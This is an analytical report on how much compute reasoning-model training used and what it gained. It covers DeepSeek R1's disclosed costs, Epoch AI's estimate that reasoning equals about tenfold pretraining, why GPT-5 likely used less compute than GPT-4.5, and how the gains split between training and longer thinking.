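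*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, explains that the first of the two reinforcement learning rounds uses only rules to calculate rewards because the model's new reasoning skills are still fragile. The second round can add neural networks that predict human preferences, but these networks are easier to exploit than rules. DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 updates.

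The scores after each stage show what the different kinds of training contributed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| V3-Base after the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning round | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

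The second row is the most surprising. Fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand traces raised its AIME score from about 16 percent to 59 percent. This step took very little compute, but it was distillation from another DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, and relied on the compute DeepSeek had already used for that model's reinforcement learning.

Distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning for smaller models. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME. Another copy, which DeepSeek only fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 percent. A model can therefore reason well after almost no reinforcement learning of its own, so its benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much compute its developer spent on that stage.

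### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek has disclosed the following figures. The dollar amounts assume a rental price of $2 per hour for an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

| Work | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total attracted attention when the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. It covers only the work of turning an existing base model into a reasoning model, so a headline such as *DeepSeek releases R1 model trained for $294,000 on 512 H800 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) is easy to misread. Training that base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or close to $6 million at the same hourly price, and the reasoning stages added about 5 percent. The total also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory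 experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on other chips.

DeepSeek does not give the number of operations, but its settings put a ceiling on them. R1-Zero wrote 512 solutions for each of 10,400 updates, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that. Even if every solution had reached the maximum, the model would have generated only 0.21 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters and 10 operations per parameter for each token, that makes at most 8 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added no more than about 2.4 percent. (Attention over long texts would raise this ceiling somewhat.)

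Most solutions were probably far shorter than the maximum, which would make the share of operations even lower. R1-Zero's share of chip-hours was higher, at 3.6 percent of V3's, as one would expect if the chips spent much of their time on slow generation. The 800,000 fine-tuning examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and three passes over them take less than 0.1 percent of the operations used in pretraining.

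These disclosures also correct an earlier outside estimate. Epoch AI's 2025 *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites Ege Erdil's calculation that R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3. That token count is roughly ten times the maximum for R1-Zero, which accounted for most of the chip-hours. The calculation was reasonable given what was public at the time, and the error shows how far off such estimates can be even for a relatively open developer.

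### From a small addition to the larger share

In their August 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Arden Berg assume that OpenAI's early reasoning models, including o1 and o3, most likely took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were based on. They give no derivation for this figure. DeepSeek's figures suggest that the assumption holds for R1, but they are weaker evidence for o1, which OpenAI may have trained quite differently.

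Two other developers have published enough to roughly estimate the compute they used for reinforcement learning on reasoning. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, this stage took 140,000 H100-hours, which Epoch AI converts to about 10²³ FLOP, under 1 percent of the pretraining compute of the Llama model it started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it consisted of only 90 updates with 512 solutions each. If solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI read off a chart, the stage took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01 percent of pretraining. Both companies first fine-tuned their models on traces from stronger reasoning models (R1 for Nvidia, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft), so these low figures cannot be used to estimate the compute needed to reach that level for the first time.

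OpenAI has disclosed how o3's training compute compares with o1's, but not the absolute amount. In the livestream that introduced o3, the company showed a chart that plotted AIME scores against training compute and put o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not say whether the axis covered all training or only reinforcement learning. Epoch AI infers that it covered only reinforcement learning, because the chart includes an early version of o1 that scored around 25 percent with about 10,000 times less compute than o3, and a model with so little total training could hardly have scored that high. The inference is convincing, but the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is still Epoch AI's interpretation of the chart.

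Growth at that rate soon raises total training compute substantially. If reinforcement learning for a first model takes 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase brings it to 20 percent and raises the total by less than a fifth. After another tenfold increase, reinforcement learning takes twice as much compute as pretraining, and the total is almost triple the first model's. Ord observes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that increases of this size were possible only because developers started from a very low base.

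At least one developer says it has since used more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), Cursor reports this result after scaling reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Cursor gives no figures in FLOP, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

In May, Cursor similarly reported in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85 percent of this later model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15 percent is the training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot did. The 85 percent is not all reinforcement learning, however. The "additional training" may well include continued pretraining on text rich in code, since Cursor's previous model, Composer 2, had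 the same base and went through that stage first.

These ratios are weak evidence about the largest laboratories, because a company that builds on someone else's base model can exceed that model's pretraining compute while still using less than OpenAI or Google would for a single pretraining run. They do show that the "under 20 percent" figure describes the first generation of reasoning models and should not be used as a general rule in 2026.

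### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to have broken the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

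OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the comparison with GPT-5 is Epoch AI's inference. Some evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was very large. *GPT 4.5*, a collection of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. OpenAI also charged ten times as much for GPT-4.5's output tokens as for GPT-4o's.

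Epoch AI estimates that, before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute raises the total by only 2 percent, whereas tripling pretraining compute nearly triples it. Once reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, post-training was the obvious place to add more.

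Epoch AI illustrates the saving with invented round numbers. A model like GPT-4.5 might take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. If reasoning methods make up for a tenfold cut in pretraining, $20 million plus $2 million is enough for the same overall performance, a saving of about ninefold. The tenfold cut comes from Ho and Berg's estimate. The example keeps post-training at $2 million, although the article argues that OpenAI expanded that stage as far as it could. If post-training had grown to $20 million, the total would be $40 million and the saving about fivefold.

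Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, which could have produced an even better model, because scaling up post-training takes a lot of trial and error. Each trial takes more compute on a larger model, since the model has to generate its own solutions. OpenAI would also have needed more good training problems, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something better soon. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

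A shortage of chips probably contributed. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thinks a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. You's account agrees with the September article but is not independent support, because he works for the same organisation and commented on a draft of the article.

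A rival explanation is that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains, which many people concluded when GPT-4.5 disappointed them. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, rejects this, and Transformer quotes him as saying that pretraining is only "waiting for reasoning to catch up". On this view, developers put their compute into reasoning while it gives more improvement per dollar, and return to pretraining when the two are about equal. The public evidence fits both explanations, since a developer would move compute away from pretraining whether its returns had fallen or a better option had appeared.

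GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, that the company's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis found that final training runs accounted for a minority of such spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Some of the compute that reasoning methods saved in the final run may have gone into the experiments needed to make those methods work.

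Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be short. It cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning compute tenfold every four months. Starting at 1 percent of pretraining compute, reasoning compute would match it after eight months, and any further increase would require a larger total budget. The article therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. You, for his part, did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI has reported on the model's benchmark scores, but its collection on software progress contains no estimate of the model's training compute that would settle the prediction.

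## The estimate that reasoning was worth ten times more pretraining

The tenfold cut in Epoch AI's GPT-5 example comes from an August 2025 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it, on a benchmark of science questions with o1 at its high-effort setting. Their estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from about 1 to 100 times as much, with a centre near 10.

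Nobody trained a GPT-4o with nine times the compute, so the estimate relies on a fitted curve, which is also the source of most of the uncertainty in it.

### Reading compute off a curve

Ho and Berg start with the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of one family of non-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that predicts score from compute. They then use the curve to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match the reasoning model's score. They divide that amount by the training compute of the non-reasoning base model to get the compute-equivalent gain.

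An invented curve shows the arithmetic. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a score of 75 percent means odds of 3. Suppose a non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP gets half the questions right, and every tenfold increase in compute C triples the odds:

Odds = 3^(log₁₀(C / 10²⁵))

A model with 10²⁶ FLOP then scores 75 percent and one with 10²⁷ scores 90. To find the compute that goes with a given score, one solves for C:

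C = 10²⁵ × 10^(ln(odds) / ln 3)

If the base model took 10²⁵ FLOP and its reasoning version scores 74 percent, the odds are 74/26, or 2.85. The exponent is ln 2.85 / ln 3, or about 0.95, so C is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the gain is 9.

The answer depends heavily on how steep the curve is. The table keeps the same two scores and changes only the effect of compute.

| Effect of ten times more compute | Gain from a rise of 50 to 74 percent |
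|---|---|
| Odds multiply by 4 | 5.7 |
| Odds multiply by 3 | 9 |
| Odds multiply by 2 | 32 |
| Odds multiply by 1.5 | 380 |

The estimated gain also rises steeply near the top of a benchmark. On the original curve, a reasoning model that scores 90 percent has a gain of 100, and one that scores 95 percent has a gain of about 480.

The method uses the base model's own score only to fit the curve for its family. Suppose the base model scores 55 percent, five points above that curve. The same calculation would then give it a gain of 1.5 before any reasoning training. Dividing out that earlier gain would lower the reasoning model's gain from 9 to about 6.

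A sigmoid is a fairly safe choice of curve. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds for their boundary, which they drew so that 98 percent of models should fall below it. On later models, the sigmoid missed that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line independent of compute. The sigmoid and the flexible curve were also similar for leading closed models on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark behind the ninefold figure. But a handful of models may not be enough to determine how steep the sigmoid should be.

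### The models and the benchmarks

GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Ho and Berg also used MATH level 5, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition. They chose these three benchmarks because they had the most data for them.

For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4o, the base model, with o1-preview, o1-medium, o1-high and o3-high, where "medium" and "high" refer to reasoning effort. They had no Mock AIME score for o1-high, which leaves eleven combinations of model and benchmark. For Anthropic, they compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested the newer model without extended thinking and with several thinking limits of up to 64,000 tokens. The gains were similar to those for the OpenAI models.

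All the evidence comes from two companies. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok had too few models with known compute to fit a curve. Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model, and Ho and Berg had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. DeepSeek had also partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, so comparing V3 with the final R1 would start from a base model that had already learned some reasoning.

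The gains also differ between benchmarks in ways that are hard to interpret. With the longest thinking limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The OpenAI models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH level 5, while the Claude models showed the reverse. If reasoning helped more with one kind of mathematics than another, both companies' models would probably show the same order. With so little data, this reversal may be noise.

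### Tenfold compared with earlier innovations

Ho and Berg say the gain from reasoning is plausibly larger than that from the Transformer or mixture-of-experts, at least on these benchmarks. This is reasonable for mixture-of-experts, since the estimates in the second section ran from about 2 to 11. It is harder to defend for the Transformer, whose gain over the LSTM depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at a weak level of performance and 29 at a stronger one. Their curves give about 77 at 2017 compute budgets, and Ho's 2024 paper estimated the Transformer's gain at 60. The comparison is also loose because the Transformer figures are based on loss and the reasoning figures on benchmark scores.

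The tenfold gain from reasoning is better compared with gains from other kinds of post-training, and by that standard it is ordinary. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques published up to 2023 and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI gives the usual range for a single technique as 5 to 30 times.

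The 2023 survey includes some methods similar to reasoning training. One group of researchers trained a second model, called a verifier, to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions to a mathematics problem. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter one that had 26 times the training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute. Another group had people mark every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and used those marks to train a better verifier, which raised the score by 8 points. In the same experiments, a model with about 200 times more compute had scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain as 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

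That calculation assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which can produce absurd results when extended far beyond the data. For Minerva, a Google model that was fine-tuned on mathematical text and gave the most common of many sampled answers, it produced a 1.2-million-fold gain on one benchmark. The survey calls some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high. Ho and Berg's sigmoid is an improvement because it levels off as scores approach 100 percent, but it is just as vulnerable to a badly estimated slope.

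Reasoning helps on an unusually wide range of tasks. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but none on translation, although it had access to a translation tool. Reasoning models improved on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks.

### Variation across tasks

Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10 percent of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. They warn that benchmarks favour tasks with short, checkable answers, which suit reasoning training best. The share of ordinary work that gains nothing could therefore be much larger.

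The clearest contrast is between mathematics and creative work. On Mock AIME, reasoning models score far above the trend for other models. They show little advantage on Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark, or on GeoBench, in which models guess a photograph's location. OpenAI reportedly found o1-preview little better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

Ho and Berg suggest that a program can check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story, and that companies have worked harder on mathematics than on locating photographs. Limited skill with images may also hold models back on GeoBench, which tests that task. They acknowledge exceptions to this explanation. Reasoning models do better on VPCT, although it also involves images. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 beat GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute and it had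 a reputation for good writing.

A controlled experiment on smaller models had similar results. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models answer the same 1.3 million prompts with its reasoning mode on and with it off. They then fine-tuned base models of five sizes on each set of answers separately, so the two versions of each model differed only in whether their training examples included reasoning. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning with larger models trained on ordinary answers.

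| Average score | 3B, ordinary | 3B, reasoning | 7B, ordinary | 14B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 39.9 | 55.4 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 60.3 | 70.9 | 63.9 | 76.2 |
| General, open-ended | 52.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 | 66.1 |
| General, multiple choice | 72.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 82.3 |

On open-ended mathematics, the small reasoning model beat an ordinary model 4.7 times its size, but on general multiple-choice questions it did not match one 2.3 times its size. If the base models were trained on similar amounts of text, these ratios are also ratios of pretraining compute, so adding reasoning was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by more than 4.7 for the mathematics and by less than 2.3 for the multiple-choice questions. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the general multiple-choice score from 49.6 to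 43.5, so the equivalent multiplier was below 1.

*Scale or Reason?* reaches a main conclusion that sounds less favourable to reasoning. When Boizard and colleagues compared models with equal fine-tuning compute instead of equal size, a larger model trained on ordinary answers usually did as well or better, because the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times longer. Counting only fine-tuning compute suits someone who downloads a base model for free, but Ho and Berg are asking about pretraining compute, which is far larger. Even at 10,000 tokens each, 1.3 million examples make 13 billion tokens, while modern base models train on trillions. The experiment also tests distillation from a stronger model, so it cannot measure the gain from reinforcement learning in frontier models.

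Zhang and colleagues also found gains in mathematics, but their results seem to conflict with the ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond. Their boundary advanced on MATH level 5 but hardly moved on GPQA, the larger set from which the Diamond questions come. A ninefold gain should have been visible there. The test method may partly explain the conflict. If the software compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, instead of letting it write, a reasoning model has no chance to reason. Also, most models in the sample were fine-tuned versions of open models, and many had probably had no reasoning training.

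On MATH level 5, the improvement came mainly from models with a lot of pretraining compute, and there was little sign of it in models with less. This suggests that the gain grows with scale, which would be expected if reinforcement learning needs a base model that already solves some of the problems. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of all post-training together and did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

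### Reasons to doubt the figure

Ho and Berg call several parts of their method "quite suspicious", and the most basic problem is that the pairs of models are guesses. OpenAI has not said which model it used as the base for o1 or o3. Ho and Berg think o3 may well come from GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, in which case their estimate for o3 includes whatever made GPT-4.1 better. Ho has since written in his review for Epoch AI that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from the much larger GPT-4.5. The Claude comparison treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described the newer model, when used without extended thinking, as an "upgraded version" of the older one, but that upgrade could include a good deal besides reasoning.

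The two Claude models came out about four months apart. If the required compute falls by a factor of 6 to 10 a year, as the estimates from Ho and his colleagues suggest, four months of ordinary progress would reduce it by a factor of about 2, so a true gain of 5 would look like 10. The error could be larger for GPT-4o and o3, which came out almost a year apart.

As in one version of the Rosetta Stone estimate, the fitted curve also includes some of the gains from better pretraining methods as if they came from compute, which pushes the estimate the other way. This makes the curve steeper, so matching the reasoning model's score seems to take less extra compute than it would with a fixed method. In the invented example, suppose ten times more compute triples the odds across successive models but would only double them if the method stayed the same. The measured gain would then be 9 times,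 when the true gain is 32 times. Ho and Berg mention that this may make their figure too low.

The compute estimates are also uncertain. Because the gain is a ratio, it doesn't change if the estimates for every model in the family are off by the same factor, but it is sensitive to an error in GPT-4o's estimate alone. If OpenAI used three times as much compute for GPT-4o as Epoch AI thinks, and the curve stays where it is, the gain falls from 9 to 3.

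Estimating the largest gains requires extending the curve past any model that the company had trained. Ho and Berg point out that the world may not have enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than that of Grok 4. Developers could fill the gap with synthetic text, but that would probably change how performance improves with compute. A gain of 100 may therefore refer to a model that nobody could build by ordinary pretraining.

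A very large gain can also mean that pretraining is a poor way to improve at the task. Davidson and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and it applies to Mock AIME, where non-reasoning models improve slowly. In the last row of the table of invented slopes, a modest rise in score becomes a gain of 380 because more pretraining compute hardly helps. Reasoning training is then clearly the better way to raise the score, but the exact multiplier means little.

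Contamination could also make the estimated gain too high, if reasoning models had seen more of the benchmark questions during training than their base models had. The nearest test is again from Zhang and colleagues, who used the 2025 AIME problems. They predicted each model's score on these from its score on an older set of mathematics problems, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This rules out only a large effect on the 2025 AIME problems, which are not one of Ho and Berg's three benchmarks.

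Some of these errors make the central figure too high and others make it too low, so there is no obvious way to correct it. Strong evidence shows that reasoning models beat their predecessors by a wide margin on mathematics and science, and a gain of at least several-fold on those tasks seems likely. But there is little evidence for choosing 10 over 5 or 30. The figure also does not show how much of the gain comes from the training and how much from the longer answers, which Ho and Berg's main estimates combine.

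### Evidence since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the calculation with 2026 models. Epoch AI's collection on software progress, whose latest entry is from September 2026, contains no update to the article. Ho's February 2026 review still gives a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models. An update would be harder now because a new curve needs recent models that weren't trained to reason, and leading developers train nearly all their models to reason.

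The closest follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested eight kinds of trend line on four measures of capability over time. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall on three of the four: Epoch AI's general capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of task that models can complete in tests by the evaluation group METR. On these three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

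The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted this measure best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind, but notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

Ho and Berg tried to express the one-off jump in units of compute. The faster trend afterwards suggests that a fixed factor of 10 may not describe later reasoning models, though it does not show that their compute-equivalent gain has grown. Over the same period, developers were also increasing training compute and letting models write longer answers, and the trend lines cannot separate these changes.

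### The saving after the cost of reasoning training

A ninefold gain is not a ninefold saving, because the reasoning training uses compute too. If G is the gain and r is the compute for reasoning training as a fraction of the base model's compute, then:

Net saving = G / (1 + r)

Ho and Berg assume that the extra compute is at most 20 percent. At that limit, a gain of 9 gives a net saving of 9 / 1.2, or 7.5. The next table keeps the gain at 9 and varies the extra compute.

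| Extra compute for reasoning training | Total compute (base model = 1) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 4.5 |
| 200% | 3 | 3 |
| 800% | 9 | 1 |

For the first reasoning models, the extra training compute therefore matters little compared with the uncertainty in the gain. It matters more for later models. Reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, so both models could stay under 20 percent of pretraining compute only if o1 used less than 2 percent. If o1 used the full 20 percent, o3 used 200 percent, and a ninefold gain would leave only a threefold saving. A developer who doubles total training compute would normally expect a larger gain, so the lower rows show the saving if the gain stayed the same and are not a forecast.

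The formula also assumes that the gain is the same for smaller models. Ho and Berg asked how much more compute GPT-4o would need to match o1. A developer who wants to spend less would instead ask how small a base model could match GPT-4o with reasoning training. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two questions have the same answer only if the gain does not change with scale. DeepSeek's failures with small models and the results of Boizard and colleagues both suggest that weaker base models gain less, so a model with a ninth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute might fall short of GPT-4o even after reasoning training. The figure of 7.5 is safer as an estimate of how much compute OpenAI avoided using by building o1 instead of a much larger GPT-4o.

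## How much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer thinking

The roughly tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated comes partly from reasoning training, which changes the model's parameters, and partly from the far greater number of tokens the trained model writes before it answers. The training is done once, but the extra tokens use compute every time the model answers a question, so not all of the gain is a saving in training compute.

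### The Claude comparison

The effects of training and longer thinking can be separated in Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users can turn its extended thinking off. In their Epoch AI article, Ho and Berg first estimated the compute-equivalent gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and attributed it to reasoning training. They then estimated the gain with extended thinking and divided it by the first gain. This gives the gain from thinking alone, since the model's parameters are the same with thinking on or off.

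The gains from training and from longer thinking were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is tenfold, each part contributes a factor of √10, or about 3.2. By this estimate, reasoning training alone had about the same effect as tripling pretraining compute.

Even 3.2 is probably too high for the training part, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, to 20 to 60 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg acknowledge that longer answers affect both the total gain and the split between training and thinking, but they did not correct for length.

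### Comparing scores at the same length

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), made that correction with the same data. He plotted benchmark scores against the average number of tokens in an answer, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from no extended thinking to the longest limit, lie close to a straight line:

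Score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies slightly below this line. Ord treats the vertical gap between them as the gain from reinforcement learning at the same answer length. He attributes the rest of the improvement, up to the score with the longest thinking, to inference.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
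| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the 28-point gain came from answers about 30 times as long, which works out to about 19 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, doubling the length adds 19 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were at least twice as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so at least half of what looks like a training gain on this benchmark comes from longer answers.

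A similar correction works for Ho and Berg's multipliers. Suppose the gain grows as a power of the number of tokens, and 15 times as many tokens gave a gain of 3.2. Then 2.5 times as many would give about 1.5. Moving that factor from training to thinking changes the split from 3.2 each to about 2.1 for training and 4.7 for thinking. On a logarithmic scale, training then accounts for a third of the gain and longer thinking for two-thirds, which is close to Ord's result for GPQA Diamond.

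The 92 percent figure for Mock AIME is less reliable. Scores can't fall below zero, so the true curve must flatten at the bottom. A straight line therefore probably predicts too low a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its predecessor's answer length, which makes the training gain look too small. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found that most of the gain came from inference.

Ord also assumes, like Ho and Berg, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two versions, the gain at equal length includes them, and reinforcement learning contributed even less. The larger weakness is that all the figures come from one pair of models. Ord would like to see the same analysis for other companies' models and for successive generations of reasoning models.

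### Training makes the extra tokens useful

The most important reply to Ord is that the gains from training and from longer thinking depend on each other. He measured the effect of training at the base model's short answer length. Measuring it at the longer length would be equally valid, but would require a score that nobody has. The table gives points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MATH level 5.

| | Short answers | Answers 30 times as long |
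|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 0 | Unknown |
| With reasoning training | 6 | 34 |

If the base model could make no use of the extra tokens, the unknown figure would be 0, and training would add all 34 points at the longer length. If the base model could use them as well as the reasoning model does, the figure would be 28, and training would add 6 points at either length. One standard compromise is to average the effect of training over the two lengths, which attributes 20 of the 34 points (59 percent) to training in the first case and 6 (18 percent) in the second.

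The gain probably comes partly from training and partly from longer thinking. Davidson and colleagues found that prompting ordinary models to think step by step produced large gains, so these models can make some use of longer answers. But a model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably writes out its main steps without being prompted to, and without reasoning training it may not be able to make good use of thirty times as many tokens.

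Ord accepts that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use long chains of thought productively. His point is that a developer who wants the 28 points has to pay for the tokens on every question. This recurring cost is a sound reason not to treat the whole tenfold gain as a saving in training compute, but it is weaker support for the claim that training caused only 18 percent of the improvement.

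Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, disputes Ord's broader conclusion about recent progress. It argues that models use more tokens partly because they now complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, and that the model's cost should therefore be measured as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. In a later post, Redwood Research puts that fraction at roughly 3 percent for current frontier models, on tasks they complete half the time, and finds that it has not risen as models improved. This doesn't change the split between training and longer thinking for Claude, because both models answered the same questions, so larger tasks did not cause the 30-fold increase in tokens.

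The split can also change over time, because some of the inference gain in one model may become a training gain in the next. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that once a model can write good long solutions, developers can distil them into smaller models that are cheaper to run.

### Letting the base model try again

Another way to give a base model more tokens is to let it attempt a problem many times. Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

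pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10 percent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves each of seven in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 12 attempts.

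Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. All the models had the same prompts and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

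Yue and colleagues tracked how the crossover developed during a training run of their own. The share of training problems that the model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model solved 25 of these hardest problems and had at least one valid chain of thought for 24, while the trained model solved 25 and had one for 23. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a set of tests.

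The researchers also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model, using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexity no higher than the base model's own more typical solutions. This agrees with the claim that reinforcement learning mostly selects from solutions the base model could already write, but the test covered only two problems.

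With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. R1 had supplied solutions that the Qwen model was unlikely to find by itself.

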